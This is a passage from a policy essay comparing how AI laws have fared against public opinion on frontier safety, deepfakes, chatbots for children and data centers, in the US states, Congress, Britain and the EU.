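If policy is catching up, the new Congress is likely to pass at least a modest law on frontier AI in 2027 or 2028. Past steps have been small, so the law would probably require disclosure and outside audits, which Illinois has already enacted with votes from both parties. Licensing and limits on the pace of development are much less likely to win Republican votes or Trump's signature.

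On this view, states will also keep adding to their laws, especially if Congress is slow. Once a federal law is in force and people have heard of it, the share who say the government is doing too little should fall. If that share stays at around three-quarters, people either haven't noticed the law or want much more than it provides.

### The cost of waiting

Even if the law catches up, it may arrive too late to be useful. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress had passed the same bill in June 2025, most of it would have taken effect in December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The states have been slow too. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, but the first audits Illinois requires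 are due in 2028.

Delay has done harm in other fields too. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco until 2009. Cigarettes had changed little in that time, so the law still suited the product. An AI law that takes even five years to pass may be written for systems that nobody uses anymore.

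The usual reply is that early rules can miss their target too. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to control but nobody knows what harm it will do, and that by the time the harm is clear, the technology is difficult to control. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. A frontier law from early 2026 would probably have missed the important issue of AI systems that improve themselves, since the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal with them directly. Because American laws are hard to change, a badly aimed one can last for decades.

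This is a good reason to avoid writing detailed technical limits into a statute, but a weaker one for putting off incident reports and audits, which would help lawmakers decide what later rules should cover. An early law could also let an agency update the requirements, as the SAFE AI Act would, though the protection would then depend on who ran the agency.

### What would count against the view

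Without a deadline, the view that policy will eventually catch up can't be proved wrong. A fair deadline is January 2029, when the next Congress ends. If large majorities still want safety rules by then and Congress has sent the president no binding law on frontier developers, AI will look more like background checks than marijuana. A veto of a bill that passed both chambers would be a more ambiguous result, because most legislators would have moved toward the public and only the president would have blocked the law.

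A law that removed the state rules without replacing them with federal duties would be stronger evidence against the view, and it could come sooner. Such a law would move policy away from what the majority wants, which delay can't explain.

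## Comparing AI issues and countries

Public support explains little about which AI laws pass. Large majorities of Americans want limits on intimate deepfakes, data centers and frontier models, but governments have acted faster on deepfakes and data centers than on frontier safety. The largest technology companies endorsed the deepfake law, while data center limits spread despite business opposition because local voters cared so much about the issue. Britain has a similar gap between public support and law, without American-style campaign spending. The European Union passed binding rules for frontier models, then postponed other parts of the same law.

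### What each account predicts

Each account of the gap implies something about where law should move quickly and where it should stall:

| Account | Across AI issues | Across countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow opinion | Law passes where support survives a real campaign | Governments can drop popular promises because few people held firm views |
| Low salience | Law passes where voters are watching | Quiet issues produce a gap in every democracy |
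| Industry money | Law passes where companies don't object | The gap is smaller where campaign spending is low |
| Elite framing | Law passes where officials see victims instead of a race | Policy changes with leaders' priorities, even if opinion doesn't |
| Ordinary delay | Older problems have more law | Rules accumulate and governments rarely cut them back |

The comparison covers only four issues and three political systems, which differ in many ways at once. Intimate deepfakes have sympathetic victims, an inexpensive remedy and few corporate defenders, so a quick law on them is consistent with nearly every explanation. A case is more useful for testing the explanations when they predict different outcomes.

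The American issues compare as follows:

| Issue | Public opinion | Visibility | Industry | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intimate deepfakes | 84% for a ban | Famous and teenage victims | Largest companies endorsed the bill | Federal law in May 2025 |
| Chatbots and children | Most want AI companies liable for harms | Lawsuits over teenagers' suicides | Opposed the strictest bill | California disclosure law, but a veto of tighter limits |
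| Data centers | 61% to 71% against one nearby | Very high where companies want to build | Business groups opposed limits | Many local bans, a pause in New York, a veto in Maine |
| Frontier safety | 71% to 89% for testing and disclosure | Low until 2026 | Divided | Laws in three states, none from Congress |

### Intimate deepfakes

In October 2023 two teenagers, Elliston Berry in Texas and Francesca Mani in New Jersey, learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude images of them. Neither their schools nor the social media companies helped much. Berry's mother contacted Senator Ted Cruz, whose office drafted the TAKE IT DOWN Act (Chow, 2025, *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse*). Trump signed it 19 months after the girls learned of the images.

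The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether real or made with AI. Websites must remove the images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*, and the Senate passed it unanimously.

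Support for restricting deepfakes was no higher than support for frontier safety testing. In January 2024, just after fake images of Taylor Swift had spread online, the AI Policy Institute found that 84% of voters wanted to make non-consensual deepfake pornography illegal. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* reports that 80% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats wanted to require platforms to remove unauthorized deepfakes. The AI Policy Institute and Verasight found similar levels of support for disclosure and testing of frontier models.

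The companies took a very different position on the act, which Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, TikTok, X and the US Chamber of Commerce all endorsed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told Chow that a main reason was that the bill didn't change Section 230, which protects platforms from civil liability for what their users post. Companies worry that any exception to that law will lead to more. The main critics were civil liberties groups, which had good arguments but little power to stop such a widely supported bill. Twelve of them warned the Senate that people could misuse the removal rule to suppress lawful speech.

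This counts against a simple version of the low-salience view. Very few voters would have named deepfakes as the country's most important problem, yet Congress acted. Low salience seems to stop a popular law mainly when someone powerful opposes it, or when nobody in office will work hard for it. The bill needed that work after failing in the previous Congress, where the Senate passed it but the House didn't. A December 2024 spending deal that included it collapsed after Elon Musk and Trump opposed the deal. Cruz then became chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Melania Trump's support helped the bill get time on the House floor.

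Cruz was also the leading Senate advocate of the moratorium on state AI laws, which he promoted within weeks of the signing. He evidently didn't object to all AI laws, and he treated a law for teenage victims differently from a law on how companies develop models, as the elite-framing view would predict. But companies wanted him to take both positions, so industry influence could also explain them.

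The delay view explains the difference less well. Congress began paying serious attention to both deepfakes and frontier AI in 2023, so the age of the issue can't explain why only deepfakes have a federal law. A criminal ban is easier to write than a testing regime, which explains some of the difference in timing, but probably not years of it.

### Chatbots, children and the California ballot

By the fall of 2025, several parents had sued AI companies after their children's suicides, and the dangers chatbots posed to children were national news. Public opinion also favored regulation. An Institute for Family Studies poll of 6,200 voters found that most wanted AI companies to be liable for harms, according to The Washington Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026).

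On October 13, 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies to tell users of companion chatbots that they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think it was a person. Companies must also have a plan for conversations about suicide and remind children to take breaks, and people harmed by a violation can sue. The same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He wrote that the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products. Technology trade groups had opposed the bill.

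He did much the same with SB 1047 and SB 53. Each time he accepted disclosure and safety plans but rejected a rule that could keep a product off the market. Low salience can't fully explain that preference, because children's use of chatbots was a much more visible subject than frontier safety. The reason could be industry pressure or a sincere dislike of broad bans.

AB 1064's sponsor, Common Sense Media, then tried to bypass him with a 2026 ballot measure. OpenAI proposed its own measure, which largely reflected existing law, CalMatters (2026) reported. Each was to include a clause saying that the measure with more "yes" votes would prevail, so OpenAI's version could have canceled the stricter one even if voters had approved both.

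The two sides merged their proposals in January 2026. The combined measure kept independent safety audits but dropped the provision letting people sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general (Axios, *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026). Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, said that competing measures would have confused voters. Other child-safety advocates thought the deal conceded too much, and the groups quoted in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* said it would shield technology companies from accountability.

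Californians therefore never got to choose between the two versions. Companies can still influence a ballot measure, even though it lets voters bypass the legislature. The merged measure proposed amending the state constitution, which required about 875,000 signatures in 2026, and sponsors usually pay people to collect them. A company that can afford a rival measure can use it to bargain. The threat of a public vote also led OpenAI to support audits and other duties that went beyond its first proposal. The case is decent evidence for the industry-money view, specifically that money influences what a law contains.

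### Data centers

Data centers are the best American test of the low-salience view, because companies want them badly and many voters are paying attention. In March 2026, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% opposed building one locally, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Only 53% opposed a nearby nuclear power plant.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports lower figures, probably because a quarter of its respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a data center. Opposition rose from 49% in the spring to 61% by the summer, but the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI hardly changed.

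Local governments have responded quickly. In November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and favored restriction in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some towns there banned all data centers, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, and 77% of voters opposed data center development (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

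These results weaken the shallow-opinion view, at least for data centers, since the majorities in polls also appeared in real votes. But towns vote on data centers mostly where residents are already angry, so 77% is too high an estimate for the whole country. Some measures were also only advisory.

States have been slower than towns to pass moratoriums on data centers. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide one in April 2026, by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate (JURIST, *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying she would have signed it with an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, the Rockefeller Institute notes. It is easier to argue that a veto protects jobs when the jobs are in a particular town. The state's Chamber of Commerce had also asked for the veto, according to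 Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. Neither chamber had passed the bill by the two-thirds needed to override her.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on July 14, a month after the legislature passed its own one-year moratorium (King (2026), in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*). Her order pauses state environmental permits for most data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, with exemptions including those used mainly for medical care or education. The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, which Hochul expects to take about a year, though the order has no fixed deadline (Foley & Lardner (2026), in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*). Some legislators wanted more, and a bill with stringent rules for data centers was still on its way to her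 desk on December 2 (Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

Less than four months before the order, Hochul had signed amendments that took the strongest duties out of the RAISE Act. The two decisions make a useful comparison because her state, her party and the companies lobbying her were largely the same for both. She was tougher on data centers, the issue voters cared about more, which is good evidence for the low-salience view. Her order also counts against the idea that the industry can block whatever it dislikes, since AI companies need data centers far more than they need to avoid publishing a safety report.

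Besides salience, the two issues differ in what officials must do to stop a project. A data center needs permits, so an official can block it by doing nothing or by telling an agency to wait. A developer needs no permit to release a frontier model, so officials have to pass a law before they can prevent the release. The bias toward the status quo therefore helps AI developers in Congress but hurts them at the zoning board. Companies also have less reason to spend heavily on any single local vote, because a company that loses in one Ohio town can build in another. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, notes that most restrictions so far have come from local governments, where both conditions hold.

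### Britain

In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. A British government with a majority that large can pass almost any bill. It faces no filibuster or presidential veto, and by convention the House of Lords doesn't reject measures promised in a manifesto.

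Parker (2025) writes in *Great (public) expectations* that eighteen months later, the government had not even proposed an AI bill. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" in favor of finding specific areas that needed rules. A narrow law on a few frontier developers could still fit that approach. Legislative obstacles can't explain why the government had not tried to pass one.

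British opinion looks much like American opinion. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that favors stronger AI regulation. In late 2025 it surveyed 1,928 adults:

- 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down.
- 82% supported mandatory safety testing.
- 38% agreed that Britain should keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules.
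- 84% were concerned that the government would put the needs of technology companies ahead of the public's.

Agreement bias probably inflates the 89%, but it would also have raised the 38%, which is 51 points lower. An earlier survey by the institute suggests that demand was growing. In 2024, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten points from 2022–23.

Britain is most useful for testing whether the gap between public support for AI regulation and actual law depends on heavy election spending. In the year before a general election, a party contesting every seat in Great Britain can spend up to roughly £34 million nationally, and the limit for an outside group is below £1 million. Political advertising on television and radio is illegal. Leading the Future therefore could not legally campaign in Britain on anything like its American scale. Britain still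 had a gap, so heavy election spending isn't necessary to produce one.

That doesn't rule out industry influence. British spending limits don't cover lobbying, and a government short of economic growth has other reasons to please technology companies. In September 2025, American companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, much of it in AI. Charles Lindblom described this kind of business power.

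Elite framing also fits Britain well. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said in early 2025 that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it" and give businesses stability. His government had come to present AI mainly as a source of growth, while the public still wanted safety first. Low salience may have made the change politically safe for him, since the 2024 election was mostly about living costs, the health service and immigration. The delay view fits poorly because policy moved away from the promise instead of slowly toward it.

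Britain isn't a fully independent case, however. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. If so, American policy caused some of Britain's gap between public support and law, and the comparison is weaker evidence of what would happen in a country without that influence.

### The European Union

The European Union has a binding AI law, unlike the United States and Britain, which promised one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $300 million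 for a company with $10 billion in revenue, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Industry had tried to prevent binding rules for general-purpose models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to help European developers such as Mistral. The European Parliament insisted on legal duties and got them, though in a lighter form than it wanted. Industry pressure evidently doesn't always win, even on a technical subject that few voters follow. The EU may have succeeded partly because it already had an AI bill in progress when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, whereas Congress had to start from nothing. That fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

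The EU then changed direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the act, and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, gave final approval on June 29, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the main changes:

- Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, will start on December 2, 2027, rather than August 2, 2026.
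- Rules for high-risk AI inside products will start on August 2, 2028.
- Machinery is exempt from the act's direct requirements, though the Commission can set AI safety rules for it separately.
- Companies that generate AI content got a shorter grace period for making it identifiable, three months instead of six.
- The act now bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

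The revision also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the revision as a broad pause. The revision postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not the duties on developers of the most capable models.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he recommended rules that depend on how AI is used, but those are the rules Europe postponed. Something similar happened to Colorado's use-based act. Such rules affect every bank or employer that buys AI, so they create far more opponents than a rule for a few large developers. A frontier law might be easier to defend once it exists, even though companies fight hard to stop it from passing.

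Voters don't seem to have asked for the delay. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% of Europeans agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The statement was one-sided and concerned only workplaces, so it is a weak guide to opinion on the whole act. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the act was still a draft. It found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate. The thermostatic model would predict this, but a single survey can't show which opinion came first.

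The pressure for delay came mostly from political leaders and business. In late 2024 EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" after Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned that Europe was losing competitiveness. The technical standards companies needed for the high-risk rules also weren't ready. Even so, leaders' priorities changed much more visibly than public opinion did, which supports the elite-framing view. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the liberal Renew group and several groups on the right thought the changes too timid, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

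The EU is mixed evidence for the delay view, which holds that law gradually catches up. It shows that a legislature can pass strong rules within a few years, but also that officials can postpone them before they take effect. If the high-risk rules start in December 2027 as planned, the postponement will look like a pause. A second postponement would be harder to reconcile with the delay view.

The Greens and the Left welcomed the ban on sexual deepfakes, and Britain made creating them a crime in 2025. All three political systems have passed laws on intimate deepfakes, though they treat other AI rules very differently. These laws are the clearest sign that governments can legislate quickly on AI when the victims are easy to picture and large companies don't object.
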